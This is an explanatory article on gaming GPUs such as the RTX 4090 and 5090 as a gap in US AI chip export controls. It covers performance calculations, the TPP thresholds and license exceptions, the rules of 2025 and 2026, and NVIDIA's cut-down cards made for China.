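# Consumer and gaming GPUs as a loophole in AI chip governance

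## Gaming graphics cards and the controls on AI chips

A gaming card, or consumer GPU, is a graphics card sold to the public for PC games. The fastest ones, such as NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 4090 and RTX 5090, can also run AI models and train small ones. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the data-center processors that AI companies use for the same work, mainly to keep them out of China. Those restrictions, like most proposals for governing AI through its hardware, are looser for gaming cards than for data-center GPUs. Critics call this a loophole. Others say officials left gaming cards alone on purpose, and for good reasons.

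### Why a games processor can do AI work

A graphics processing unit (GPU) applies one instruction to thousands of numbers at once, while a central processor (CPU) works through varied instructions a few at a time. Engineers designed GPUs this way for games. A 3D scene is made of triangles, and whenever the player moves, the computer finds each corner's new position on the screen by multiplying its coordinates by a small grid of numbers, called a matrix. Millions of corners need the same calculation and none depends on another's result, so the GPU can process them in parallel.

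A neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots and image generators, consists of layers of adjustable numbers called weights. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and passes the result on. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) write in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that GPUs suit AI better than CPUs do because the core of the work reduces to multiplying matrices and vectors. In 2017 NVIDIA began adding dedicated circuits for this multiplication, called Tensor Cores. The first version multiplied two four-by-four matrices and added a third in one cycle of the processor's clock.

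Gaming cards have Tensor Cores too, and games use them. NVIDIA's DLSS software runs a neural network on the card to generate some pixels and whole frames instead of rendering them the usual way. Removing these AI circuits would therefore make a gaming card worse at games. In a presentation, NVIDIA (2025) also described its gaming chips as having the same architecture as its newest data-center chips, tuned for graphics.

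The two main kinds of AI work are training and inference. Training sets a network's weights by running examples through it, measuring the error, adjusting every weight slightly to reduce it, and repeating this an enormous number of times. Inference means running the finished model to get an answer. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that a single training run takes far more computation than a single inference. Most AI computing still goes to inference, because so many people use the models. Fine-tuning, a short extra round of training, can be very cheap. Sastry and colleagues cite a case in which researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and one GPU.

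The hardware a user needs depends on the job. One good gaming card is enough for inference on a modest model, while training a leading model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data.

### A gaming card beside a data-center GPU

The two kinds of product differ in memory as well as speed. The memory on a graphics card (VRAM) limits how large a model the card can hold. A weight stored in 16 bits takes two bytes, so a language model with 70 billion weights needs 140 gigabytes. Developers can round the weights to 4 bits each, which cuts that to 35 gigabytes, still slightly too much for an RTX 5090. Smaller models fit easily. According to NVIDIA, the image generator FLUX.dev needs over 23 gigabytes at 16 bits and under 10 at 4 bits.

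Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the processor can read that memory. It often limits a chatbot's speed, because the processor has to read all the model's weights again for each new token (a word or piece of a word). If a model fills 20 gigabytes and serves one user, a card that reads about 1,000 gigabytes a second can produce at most 50 tokens a second, however fast its arithmetic is. An H100, which reads 3,350 gigabytes a second, can produce at most about 167.

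The interconnect is the set of links over which processors exchange data when they work on the same job. When several GPUs train one model, each processes different examples, and after every step they must combine their corrections to the weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, that means exchanging about 14 gigabytes per step. NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs, moves that much in about 0.016 seconds at its advertised rate on the H100. PCI Express, the standard slot that connects a card to the rest of a PC, takes more than 0.2 seconds on an RTX 4090. NVIDIA used to offer NVLink on its best gaming cards. NVIDIA's *Compare GeForce Graphics Cards* lists it for the RTX 3090 but not for the RTX 4090, and NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* page lists the RTX 5090 as not supporting it either.

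The table compares the two gaming cards with the H100, the data-center GPU that analysts most often use as a yardstick. The H100 figures come from NVIDIA's product page and are for the SXM version, which plugs into a special server board. Launch prices for the gaming cards come from TechSpot's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 4090* page and NVIDIA's (2025) announcement of the RTX 50 series. A launch price for the H100 is harder to find, and Del Sozzo and colleagues report that reliable release prices for data-center GPUs were not always available. The table therefore gives a rough price ratio from *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a study by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS).

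| | RTX 4090 | RTX 5090 | H100 (SXM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics memory | 24 GB | 32 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,008 GB/s | 1,792 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s |
| Interconnect | PCI Express 4.0, 64 GB/s | PCI Express 5.0, 128 GB/s | NVLink, 900 GB/s; PCI Express 5.0, 128 GB/s |
| Maximum power | 450 W | 575 W | 700 W |
| Launch price | $1,599 (2022) | $1,999 (2025) | More than ten times a high-end gaming card (IAPS) |

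Gaming cards lag furthest behind AI chips in the speed of the connections between cards. An RTX 5090 has more than half the H100's memory bandwidth but only a seventh of its top connection speed. This matters little for running models that fit on one card, but it is the main obstacle to training a large model across many cards.

Analysts measure mixed collections of chips in H100-equivalents, calculated by dividing the collection's total computing speed by the speed of one H100. Sastry and colleagues put the H100 at 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. HMC Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 Full Specs*, an entry in a hardware database, lists the RTX 4090 at 165 trillion, so six of them make one H100-equivalent. Those six cards cost about $9,600 at launch price and draw up to 2,700 watts, compared with 700 watts for one H100.

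H100-equivalents can be misleading. The same database entry lists 330 trillion operations for the RTX 4090 if the card also keeps its running totals in 16 bits, in which case three cards would equal one H100. Advertised figures are hard to compare because companies quote them for different number formats. The 3,352 trillion "AI operations" that NVIDIA advertises for the RTX 5090 at 4 bits look misleadingly close to the 3,958 trillion it lists for the H100 at 8 bits. The unit also ignores memory and the links between chips, so it overstates how useful gaming cards are for large-scale training.

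The H100 is no longer NVIDIA's top chip. NVIDIA's 2025 presentation covered a successor, Blackwell Ultra, with 288 gigabytes of memory and links twice as fast as the H100's. A gaming card that compares respectably with an H100 may therefore still be far behind what the leading AI companies use.

### Export controls and hardware-enabled mechanisms

An export control forbids companies from shipping a listed product to certain countries or buyers without a government license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, runs these controls in the United States. In October 2022 it barred companies from selling Chinese organisations the chips most relevant to AI and restricted the equipment for making such chips. It revised the rules a year later. Sastry and colleagues describe the aim as slowing the technological and especially the military progress of rival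 states by denying them the most advanced computing. Chips are suited to export controls because they are physical objects from a handful of suppliers, so officials can count them and stop them at a border. Data, algorithms and finished models are much easier to copy and pass on.

Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that recent changes in US policy could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled data-center chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. A Chinese company has less reason to settle for gaming cards if it can legally buy better data-center chips.

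A hardware-enabled mechanism moves part of the enforcement into the chip or card. In one design that Sastry and colleagues discuss, a chip exchanges data at full speed only with a pre-approved group of other chips and slowly with everything else, so its owner cannot assemble a large cluster. In another, a small extra processor on the chip holds a digitally signed license that a regulator periodically renews, and the chip slows down or stops if the license lapses. A chip might also use cryptography to prove to a regulator that it is operating within the rules. Sastry and colleagues present these as ideas for research and warn that a remote off-switch would attract attackers and invite abuse of power. They also want any limit on linking chips to leave consumers unaffected, and they say that games gain nothing from large numbers of GPUs working together. If that is right, a well-designed limit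 on linking would have almost no effect on players. A license that needs renewal would affect everyone who owned such a card, because the chip in their PC would slow down or stop if the license lapsed.

### Loophole or deliberate exemption

Export controls treat gaming cards more lightly, but they don't exempt all of them. PC Gamer's *No more Nvidia RTX 4090 GPUs for China* reported that the RTX 4090 became the first gaming card to fall under the controls in 2023. Its computing speed exceeds a legal threshold. Slower cards remain uncontrolled, and Asia Times notes that Chinese customers can still buy the RTX 5080. An IAPS study written before OpenAI released GPT-5 described an exception under which BIS could let cards above the threshold go to China without a full license, because NVIDIA had not "designed or marketed" them for data centers. Under that wording, a card's treatment depends partly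 on how its maker presents it, so two chips with similar performance can fall under different rules.

IAPS pointed to news reports that Chinese workshops were refitting gaming cards for AI work, by adding memory or reshaping them to fit servers, and that resellers were stockpiling them. It estimated that Chinese buyers could acquire millions of gaming cards within the decade, and that these cards offered three to six times as much theoretical computing power per dollar as data-center GPUs. More recently, the hardware news site Wccftech reported in *NVIDIA's "Banned" RTX 5090s Mysteriously Surface in China* that barred cards were on the Chinese market. It guessed that most would go to AI work, which is plausible given the card's 32 gigabytes of memory.

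A rough calculation shows that training a leading AI model on gaming cards would take thousands of them. Sastry and colleagues estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, required about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and they assume that chips in training reach 30 percent of their top speed. On those figures, a single RTX 4090 would need nearly 13,000 years. Ten thousand of them, at a launch price of some $16 million in total, would need about 15 months if they could share the work without any loss of speed. The links between the cards are too slow for that, so training would take longer. But Sastry and colleagues see nothing that rules out training on many linked gaming cards in principle, and they doubt that the loss of speed would deter a determined buyer.

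One argument for exempting gaming cards is that almost none of the tens of millions of people who play games on them will ever train an AI model that would concern a government. Sastry and colleagues recommend keeping consumer hardware out of AI chip rules as far as possible, to protect privacy and to avoid concentrating power over ordinary computing. They estimate that data-center AI chips made up less than 1 percent of all high-end chips produced in 2022, so rules limited to those chips would leave nearly everyone unaffected. Extending the rules to gaming cards would also be expensive to enforce. NVIDIA named eleven board partners, the companies that build and sell finished cards around its chips, when it announced the RTX 50 series, and shops all over the world sell the cards. BIS, which would have to monitor that trade, was already short of staff on a budget of $191 million when IAPS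 examined the problem.

Even IAPS, which made the fullest case that gaming cards are a gap, advised BIS to keep the distinction between consumer and data-center products for the time being. It knew of no technical definition that chip designers could not get around. It also expected a stockpile of gaming cards to provide at most about a fifth of the computing power of the AI chips that China makes for itself. On this evidence, "loophole" fairly describes the rule's effect but is misleading about its origin, because officials knew what they were leaving out. Whether they were right depends mainly on the speed of the cards and the number that reach AI users, both of which have changed since.

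The word "loophole" is also used in other disputes about chips. The Next Web's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (2026) concerns Chinese companies' purchases of data-center chips and the difficulty of tracing who owns the buyer, and closing that loophole would not address gaming cards.

Someone who has to decide what to do about gaming cards faces five questions, and it helps to take them in order:

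1. Do the export rules cover this particular card, and if so, does an exception let it through anyway?
2. What can the card do in real AI work, alone and in groups?
3. How many such cards exist, and how many could one buyer gather?
4. Can distributors and shops tell a bulk purchase for AI from ordinary trade?
5. Could the card itself carry a limit, on linking or on where it works, that its owners would accept and could not easily remove?

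A card that does little useful AI work needs no further attention, however many people own one. If a card is capable but buyers can gather only a few hundred, checks on large orders may be enough. Limits built into the hardware would affect every owner, and are worth considering only if capable cards reach AI users in large numbers and checks on sales cannot prevent this.

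## Working out whether a gaming card is controlled

The United States lists the AI chips it controls in entry 3A090 of its export regulations. The entry covers a gaming card only if the card's total processing performance (TPP), a measure of arithmetic speed, is at least 4,800. An exporter needs a license or an exception to send such a card to China. BIS (2023) gave the entry roughly its present form in October 2023, when it simplified the calculation and created an exception for some chips above the threshold. In 2025, BIS added a separate requirement based on memory bandwidth, which seems to cover at least one card with a TPP below 4,800.

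### Calculating TPP

Chip companies do not advertise speed in the way that BIS counts it, so the calculation takes some care. BIS's formula, as the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official gazette, printed it in January 2025, is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate steps the chip can perform each second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, which is the basic operation in multiplying matrices. The industry counts each step as two operations, so "2 × MacTOPS" is normally the figure on the data sheet. The bit length is the number of bits in each of the numbers being multiplied. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers.

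If a chip scores differently in different formats, the highest score counts. BIS uses the chip's theoretical peak speed, which it assumes is the highest speed the manufacturer claims, so a reviewer's slower measurement doesn't affect the score. It counts only the speed on dense matrices, where the chip performs every multiplication. NVIDIA's Tensor Cores can skip half the work if enough of a network's weights are zero, a feature called sparsity. The "AI TOPS" figures that NVIDIA advertises for its gaming cards assume sparsity is in use, so an exporter has to halve them before calculating the score.

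For the RTX 5090, half of the advertised 3,352 trillion operations per second is 1,676 trillion, and multiplying 1,676 by 4 bits gives a TPP of 6,704, far above the threshold. The RTX 5090D, a version for China with slower AI arithmetic, is advertised at 2,375 trillion. The same calculation gives it a TPP of 4,750, about 1 percent below the threshold.

The table repeats the calculation for other cards, using the manufacturers' advertised speeds and chip areas. The RTX 4090D is an earlier card for China, the RTX PRO 6000 is a workstation card, and the Radeon RX 9070 XT is a gaming card from AMD, NVIDIA's main rival.

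| Card | Advertised speed (trillions a second, with sparsity) | Bits | TPP | Chip area | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 1,321 | 8 | 5,284 | 609 mm² | 8.7 |
| RTX 4090D | 1,177 | 8 | 4,708 | 609 mm² | 7.7 |
| RTX 5080 | 1,801 | 4 | 3,602 | 378 mm² | 9.5 |
| RTX 5090 | 3,352 | 4 | 6,704 | 750 mm² | 8.9 |
| RTX 5090D | 2,375 | 4 | 4,750 | 750 mm² | 6.3 |
| RTX PRO 6000 (workstation) | 4,000 | 4 | 8,000 | 750 mm² | 10.7 |
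| Radeon RX 9070 XT | 1,557 | 4 | 3,114 | 357 mm² | 8.7 |

Only the RTX 4090, the RTX 5090 and the RTX PRO 6000 reach a TPP of 4,800. TPP applies to each chip separately, so each RTX 4090D still scores 4,708 when eight of them are in one server.

### Performance density and the data-center test

The last column of the table matters only for chips that a company designs or markets for data centers. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. It catches small, efficient chips, which a buyer could otherwise use in larger numbers to match the computing power of bigger chips. BIS counts only the area of logic made with modern, non-planar transistors, so a designer cannot lower the density by adding cheap silicon from an older process.

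For data-center chips there are two categories:

| Category | Data-center chips it covers |
|---|---|
| 3A090.a (stricter) | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 with a density from 1.6 to below 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Note 2 to the entry exempts a chip from both categories if it is not "designed or marketed for use in datacenters" and its TPP is below 4,800. Most gaming cards are exempt for this reason. Without the note, the entry would cover every card in the table, because all of them have a TPP above 1,600 and a density above 5.92. NVIDIA can sell the RTX 5080 in China as a gaming card, but the same chip in a data-center product would fall into the stricter category. In effect, a gaming card can be three times as fast as a dense data-center chip before the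 entry covers it.

A computer does not become controlled because it contains an exempt card. A gaming PC with an RTX 5080 can therefore be exported as freely as the card itself, while one with an RTX 5090 faces the same restrictions as that card.

BIS does not define "designed or marketed" in the entry, which could matter for the RTX PRO 6000. NVIDIA sells this card for professional workstations. It has 96 gigabytes of memory and uses the same chip as the RTX 5090, with more of the chip's circuits switched on. Its TPP of 8,000 makes it a controlled product however NVIDIA markets it. But the license exceptions described below cover a chip this fast only if it is not designed or marketed for data centers, and NVIDIA also sells a Server Edition of the card, with the same chip, for data centers.

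If the test applies to the chip, the workstation card fails, and by the same logic the RTX 5090 might too. If it applies to the finished product, the workstation card passes and the Server Edition fails. The second reading is more likely, because BIS asks exporters for a data sheet showing how the item is designed and marketed, and data sheets usually describe products. Even then, promoting a workstation card for server use could be enough to disqualify it, because the wording is "designed or marketed", not "designed and marketed".

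### How people get the test wrong

Someone who forgets to halve the advertised speed will calculate 7,204 for the RTX 5080 and wrongly conclude that it needs a license. It is just as easy to clear a controlled card by mistake. NVIDIA quoted speeds for the RTX 40 series at 8 bits and for the RTX 50 series at 4, so someone who assumes 4 bits for both will calculate 2,642 for the RTX 4090 and conclude that it doesn't need a license.

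Using the wrong one of the RTX 4090's two 16-bit speeds is another easy mistake. The slower speed, 165 trillion operations per second, gives a TPP of 2,640, and the faster one, 330 trillion with 16-bit running totals, gives 5,280. Only the faster speed counts, because BIS uses the bit length of the numbers being multiplied, regardless of the bit length of the running total, and takes the highest TPP.

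In April 2024 several news sites applied the wrong test. TweakTown's *US government is adjusting export regulations for China* reported that the RTX 4090D and the H20, a data-center chip NVIDIA designed for China, were now banned because they exceeded 70 teraflops (trillions of calculations a second). PC Gamer made a similar mistake, then corrected it in *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China* (2024) after hearing from NVIDIA. The 70-teraflop limit was not new, and it applies to whole computer systems, such as NVIDIA's DGX H100 server. It uses adjusted peak performance, a weighted measure that depends partly on how many processors share the same memory. Reporters had compared the limit with the ordinary speed of a single card, which is 73.5 teraflops for the RTX 4090D.

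PC Gamer's correction misstates TPP as double the chip's highest throughput, multiplied by the bit length. The doubling applies to multiply-accumulate steps, and data sheets already include it. Anyone who applied the article's formula to the RTX 4090D's data sheet would get about 9,400 and wrongly conclude that the card was banned.

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024), which took effect on the day of the supposed ban, mostly corrected errors in the October 2023 text. If anything, the rule was lenient towards gaming cards, since in two parts of the regulations it replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for "less sensitive" chips, meaning those outside the strict data-center category. One commenter had warned BIS that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the original 2022 controls. BIS disagreed but simplified the calculation. The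 confusion of April 2024 suggests that the commenter was partly right.

### License Exception NAC

A card above 4,800 can enter China under License Exception NAC (Notified Advanced Computing), which requires notice to BIS instead of a full license. NAC covers Macau and Country Group D:5, the regulations' list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. It also covers companies headquartered in those places, wherever they operate. A companion exception, ACA (Advanced Computing Authorized), requires no notice and covers two other lists of countries, D:1 and D:4, the second of which includes the United Arab Emirates.

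Both exceptions exclude data-center chips in the stricter category, such as the H100. They can be used for weaker data-center chips in 3A090.b and for faster chips that are not data-center products. The RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 are the only gaming cards in the table in this last group, and the slower cards do not need an exception.

BIS's *Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)* sets out the notification procedure. The exporter must have a written purchase order and must file the notice at least 25 days before shipping. The notice gives the product's TPP and performance density and includes a data sheet or other evidence of how the company designed and marketed it. Within 25 days, BIS either confirms that the exporter can use NAC or tells it to apply for a license. One notice can cover repeated shipments to the same end user, up to the quantity and value the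 exporter initially stated.

In separate guidance, BIS limits each notice to six items and recommends including only one model number. "Items" presumably means products rather than individual cards, since the exporter also states a quantity. A notice may name only one final recipient and one end user, and no distributor may be a party to it.

These conditions make NAC almost useless for ordinary gaming sales, because manufacturers sell cards through distributors and shops, and nobody knows the end user until a customer buys one. NAC works much better for an organisation buying a stated number of cards for its own use, but such a buyer is more likely than a gamer to want them for AI.

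Outsiders cannot easily find out how often BIS accepts these notices. BIS has said that the law requires it to keep certain licensing information confidential unless releasing it would serve the national interest. NVIDIA's behaviour is some evidence that NAC did not offer a practical way into Chinese shops. PC Gamer reported in April 2024, months after NAC came into force, that NVIDIA had been unable to sell the standard RTX 4090 in China, and by then the company had designed the slower RTX 4090D to sell there instead. BIS may still have approved individual corporate orders.

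### The bandwidth requirement of April 2025

TPP measures arithmetic but not memory, so the H20 could stay within the 2023 limits by having slow enough arithmetic, even though its memory was very fast. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs* (2025) reported that the US government told NVIDIA on April 9, 2025 that it would need a license to export the chip to China. Nellis and Freifeld, in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, reported that the restriction also covered AMD's MI308 and equivalent chips.

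BIS did not publish this requirement as a rule. The law firm Miller & Chevalier, in its *Trade Compliance Flash* (2025), concluded that BIS had apparently used "is informed" letters, which it sends privately to a company to impose a license requirement on that company. The exact terms are therefore known only at second hand. TrendForce, a market research firm, passed on press reports of what Intel had told its clients. By that account, a chip needs a license for China if it has any of the following:

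- memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes a second
- input and output bandwidth of 1,100 gigabytes a second
- a combined total of 1,700 gigabytes a second

The RTX 5090D passes the TPP test but fails this one. It has the same memory bandwidth as the RTX 5090, 1,792 gigabytes a second, and its PCI Express connection adds 128, for a total of 1,920. The RTX 4090D and the RTX 5080 are well below all three limits. Wccftech's *GeForce RTX 5090D Is Reportedly Getting Banned In China In Q2* attributed the end of RTX 5090D sales to these limits. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly halts RTX 5090D deliveries in China* also described the halt but noted that NVIDIA had made no official statement.

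It is uncertain whether the requirement formally covers gaming cards. NVIDIA's filing described it as covering the H20 and other circuits that match the H20's bandwidth. That wording would exclude the RTX 5090D, because the H20's memory bandwidth is about 4,000 gigabytes a second, more than twice the gaming card's. The RTX 5090D would be covered under Intel's lower figures, and NVIDIA seems to have treated those as binding, since the replacement card it later made for China has a memory bandwidth of 1,344 gigabytes a second, just under the reported limit.

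An exporter cannot use NAC for a shipment that needs a license under part 744 of the regulations, which covers dangerous end uses and end users. Miller & Chevalier understood the letters to be based on the risk of diversion to Chinese supercomputers, which is a part 744 concern. If so, and if the letter to NVIDIA covers the RTX 5090, NVIDIA can no longer use NAC for the card.

### The case-by-case policy of January 2026

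For most of this period, an exporter who applied for a full license to send a controlled chip to China could expect a refusal. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS had in mind NVIDIA's H200, a data-center chip with the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more memory. NVIDIA's advertised speed for the H100 gives a TPP of 15,832, so the policy opened a path to China for chips more than twice as fast as the RTX 5090.

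The RTX 5090 is far below both limits. BIS did not restrict the policy to data-center products, and its definition of memory bandwidth expressly includes GDDR, the type of memory on gaming cards. In principle, an exporter can therefore apply to send RTX 5090s to China and have the application considered on its merits.

The conditions would be hard for a gaming-card company to meet, though. The policy applies only to exports from the United States. BIS still presumes denial for shipments from other countries, so a board partner that assembles cards in Taiwan would have to send them through the United States first. An independent US laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. The exporter must show that sales to China will not delay American orders, and for each product, the computing power it sends to China may not exceed half of what it has sold in the United States. It could therefore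 send China at most one RTX 5090 for every two sold to American users. The exporter also has to describe the recipient's physical security and its checks on remote users. A data-center operator can supply that information, but a chain of computer shops can say little about what happens to a card after it is sold.

An exporter probably cannot choose the milder review that BIS introduced for non-data-center chips in April 2024. BIS specified that if an application qualifies under more than one policy, the January 2026 policy and its conditions apply.

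### Shipping an RTX 5090 in December 2026

In January 2025, BIS extended the license requirement for 3A090.a chips to the whole world, but in May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the worldwide requirement. eCFR's *Regional stability*, from the government's online edition of its regulations, still listed the requirement in June 2026. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), BIS still requires a license for any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another arms-embargoed country, even if the office receiving the chips is somewhere else.

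A further rule took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) presented it mainly as a way to stop Chinese companies from renting controlled chips in foreign data centers. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it also restores the earlier license requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and adds Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying buyers headquartered in the US. The change to 3A090 that the firm describes affects chip factories and packaging companies, which must presume that an advanced chip is a controlled data-center product unless they can show otherwise, a presumption that has never applied to distributors or shops.

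Putting these rules together, and assuming that the November rule left Note 2 and the two exceptions as they were, an exporter of RTX 5090s faces the following:

| Destination or buyer | What the exporter needs |
|---|---|
| China (including Hong Kong) and Macau | A license, considered case by case if the cards leave from the United States and meet the January 2026 conditions; otherwise BIS presumes denial. NAC is available only if the April 2025 letter does not cover the card |
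| A company with Chinese headquarters, operating elsewhere | A license, which BIS presumes it will deny, or NAC on the same condition |
| Countries in groups D:1 and D:4 that are not also in D:5 | A purchase order under ACA, with no notice to BIS |
| Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand | A license, unless the buyer qualifies for the US-headquarters exclusion |
| Most other countries | No license in practice |

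The row for Brazil, Singapore and the others is the least certain. Before November, ACA covered only groups D:1 and D:4, which include none of the five countries. If BIS did not extend ACA to them, a distributor now needs a license to send RTX 5090s to a shop in Singapore but not to one in Dubai. Exporters should check the text of the November rule before they ship, because Singapore and Malaysia are major trading hubs and BIS added the five countries out of concern about diversion.

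## Cards redesigned for China to fit the limits

NVIDIA has made three gaming cards for China to stay within these limits. The RTX 4090D has fewer processor cores than the RTX 4090, the RTX 5090D has slower AI arithmetic than the RTX 5090, and the RTX 5090D V2 also has less memory. These cuts hurt AI users more than gamers, but all three cards can still do AI work.

| | RTX 4090D | RTX 5090D | RTX 5090D V2 |
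|---|---|---|---|
| On sale from | December 2023 | January 2025 | August 2025 |
| Original card | RTX 4090 | RTX 5090 | RTX 5090 |
| Cores | 14,592, down from 16,384 | 21,760, unchanged | 21,760, unchanged |
| Advertised AI speed | 11% lower | 29% lower | 29% lower |
| Graphics memory | 24 GB, unchanged | 32 GB, unchanged | 24 GB, down from 32 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,008 GB/s, unchanged | 1,792 GB/s, unchanged | 1,344 GB/s, down from 1,792 GB/s |
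| Launch price in China | 12,999 yuan | 16,499 yuan | 16,499 yuan |

### RTX 4090D: fewer cores

For the RTX 4090D, NVIDIA used the RTX 4090's chip design but switched off about one in nine of its cores, the small arithmetic units that work in parallel, and the same share of its Tensor Cores. This brought the card's TPP just under the limit. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's Cut-Down GeForce RTX 4090D For China Is Now Official*, NVIDIA didn't change the memory but restricted overclocking, which means running a chip faster than its rated speed. That restriction matters because a speedup of only 2 percent would bring the card level with the limit.

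The Chinese review site Expreview tested board partner Galax's version of the card in 16 games. TweakTown's *GALAX GeForce RTX 4090D is 5% slower for gaming* reported that the card was 5 to 6 percent slower than the RTX 4090 in games and 10 percent slower in AI work. That AI loss is about what one would expect from removing 11 percent of the cores. TechPowerUp's *GALAX GeForce RTX 4090D Tested* (2024) gave a smaller loss of 6 percent from the same review, but for productivity software in general, including AI.

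The core cut is a small obstacle for a bulk buyer. Peddie pointed out in *Nvidia 24GB RTX 4090D Dragon for China* that a data center could add about 12 percent more cards. It would need 1,123 RTX 4090Ds to match the arithmetic capacity of 1,000 RTX 4090s. The cut matters even less for a chatbot with one user, since NVIDIA did not reduce the memory bandwidth. A core cut does have the advantage of lasting, because owners cannot normally switch the missing cores back on with software.

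### RTX 5090D: slower AI arithmetic

The RTX 5090D has the same core count, clock speeds and memory as the RTX 5090. TechNode's *NVIDIA launches China-customized RTX 5090D with 29% reduction in AI performance* (2025) listed only one important difference, a 29 percent cut in advertised AI speed.

Nasir's *Nvidia cuts down the China-specific RTX 5090D AI TOPS performance* noted at the launch that NVIDIA had not explained how the card met the rules. The usual explanation is that NVIDIA capped the card's AI performance in its firmware (the software stored on the card that controls its hardware) or its driver (the software the PC uses to run the card). NVIDIA could also have built the limit permanently into the chip, which would make it much harder to remove.

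Early reports suggested much harsher restrictions. HotHardware's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090D For China Spotted With Crypto And AI Locks* described a post on the Chinese forum Chiphell claiming that the card would throttle itself after three seconds if it detected AI work, cryptocurrency mining or several cards running together. The claim came from one anonymous user before the card was on sale, and later evidence fits it poorly. Expreview has since run language models on the RTX 5090D and found it faster than its successor, the V2, which AI companies reportedly went on to buy in large numbers. Neither the test result nor the purchases would be likely if the cards throttled themselves after three seconds.

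Gamers seem to lose no performance with the RTX 5090 D. In October 2026, PassMark's *GeForce RTX 5090 D vs GeForce RTX 5090*, which compiles test results from owners' PCs, showed the Chinese card 8 percent ahead in both graphics and general computing. The two cards have the same cores and memory, so that lead probably comes from differences between the owners' PCs. PassMark's general computing test is also a poor guide to AI speed, because a cap on AI arithmetic may not affect it.

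The cap slows some kinds of AI work more than others. Training a model, reading a long prompt and answering many users at once all need a lot of arithmetic, so they could be up to 29 percent slower. A buyer would need about 1,410 RTX 5090Ds to match 1,000 RTX 5090s at these jobs. Writing an answer for a single user depends mostly on memory bandwidth, so the cap makes little difference. With a model that fills 20 gigabytes, either card can produce at most about 90 tokens a second.

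If the cap is in software, it could also fail suddenly. HWCooling's *GeForce RTX 5090 gets Chinese D version, no performance reduction* warned that people usually get past such protections sooner or later, and that an official NVIDIA driver without the restriction might leak, as one did when NVIDIA tried to limit cryptocurrency mining. It added that the Chinese state, with its capacity for espionage, had more ways around a cap than cryptocurrency miners did. A leaked driver could restore full speed on every RTX 5090D already sold, whereas a buyer of RTX 4090Ds has to pay for each extra card.

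Sales of the RTX 5090D eventually stopped for a different reason, the bandwidth requirement of April 2025. TweakTown's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090D under a 'full sales ban' in China* reported that this left the RTX 5080 as NVIDIA's fastest gaming card in China.

### RTX 5090D V2: less memory

The RTX 5090D V2, which replaced the RTX 5090D, went on sale in August 2025. The standard RTX 5090 has 16 two-gigabyte memory chips, each with its own channel to the processor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090D V2 limits AI performance even more*. For the V2, NVIDIA disabled four of these channels, left out their chips, and kept the RTX 5090D's lower AI speed.

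Each memory chip adds 112 gigabytes a second of bandwidth, so 12 chips provide 1,344 and 13 would provide 1,456. The reported US limit is 1,400, so NVIDIA could use at most 12 chips at that speed. The reported limits do not restrict memory capacity. The V2 lost 8 gigabytes of memory because NVIDIA removed chips to reduce the bandwidth and did not switch to larger ones.

Players barely notice the cut. The Chinese review site Yesky compared the V2 with the RTX 5090D, and Tom's Hardware's *Early RTX 5090D V2 benchmarks* published the results in frames per second:

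| Game | Resolution | RTX 5090D | RTX 5090D V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberpunk 2077 | 1440p | 424 | 418 |
| Cyberpunk 2077 | 4K | 290 | 289 |
| Hogwarts Legacy | 4K | 259 | 253 |
| Borderlands 3 | 4K | 164 | 161 |
| Far Cry New Dawn | 4K | 197 | 195 |

The largest gap, in Hogwarts Legacy, is 2.3 percent. Expreview also found a difference of only 1 to 2 percent in games. *Обзор видеоускорителя Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090D v2* (Воробьев, 2026), a review for the Russian site iXBT, found a slightly wider gap with the unrestricted RTX 5090, about 5 percent at high resolutions.

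AI performance drops more than gaming performance, though less than some headlines suggested. Khan's *China-Exclusive RTX 5090 D V2 Benchmarks Reveal 2% Slower Gaming Performance* reports that the V2 was up to 10 percent slower than the RTX 5090D when Expreview ran two of Meta's language models, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, in a standard set of AI tests. The article's "up to 25%" figure is for V-Ray, a program that renders 3D scenes, not for language models. It measures how much faster the older card was, which makes the V2 about 20 percent slower.

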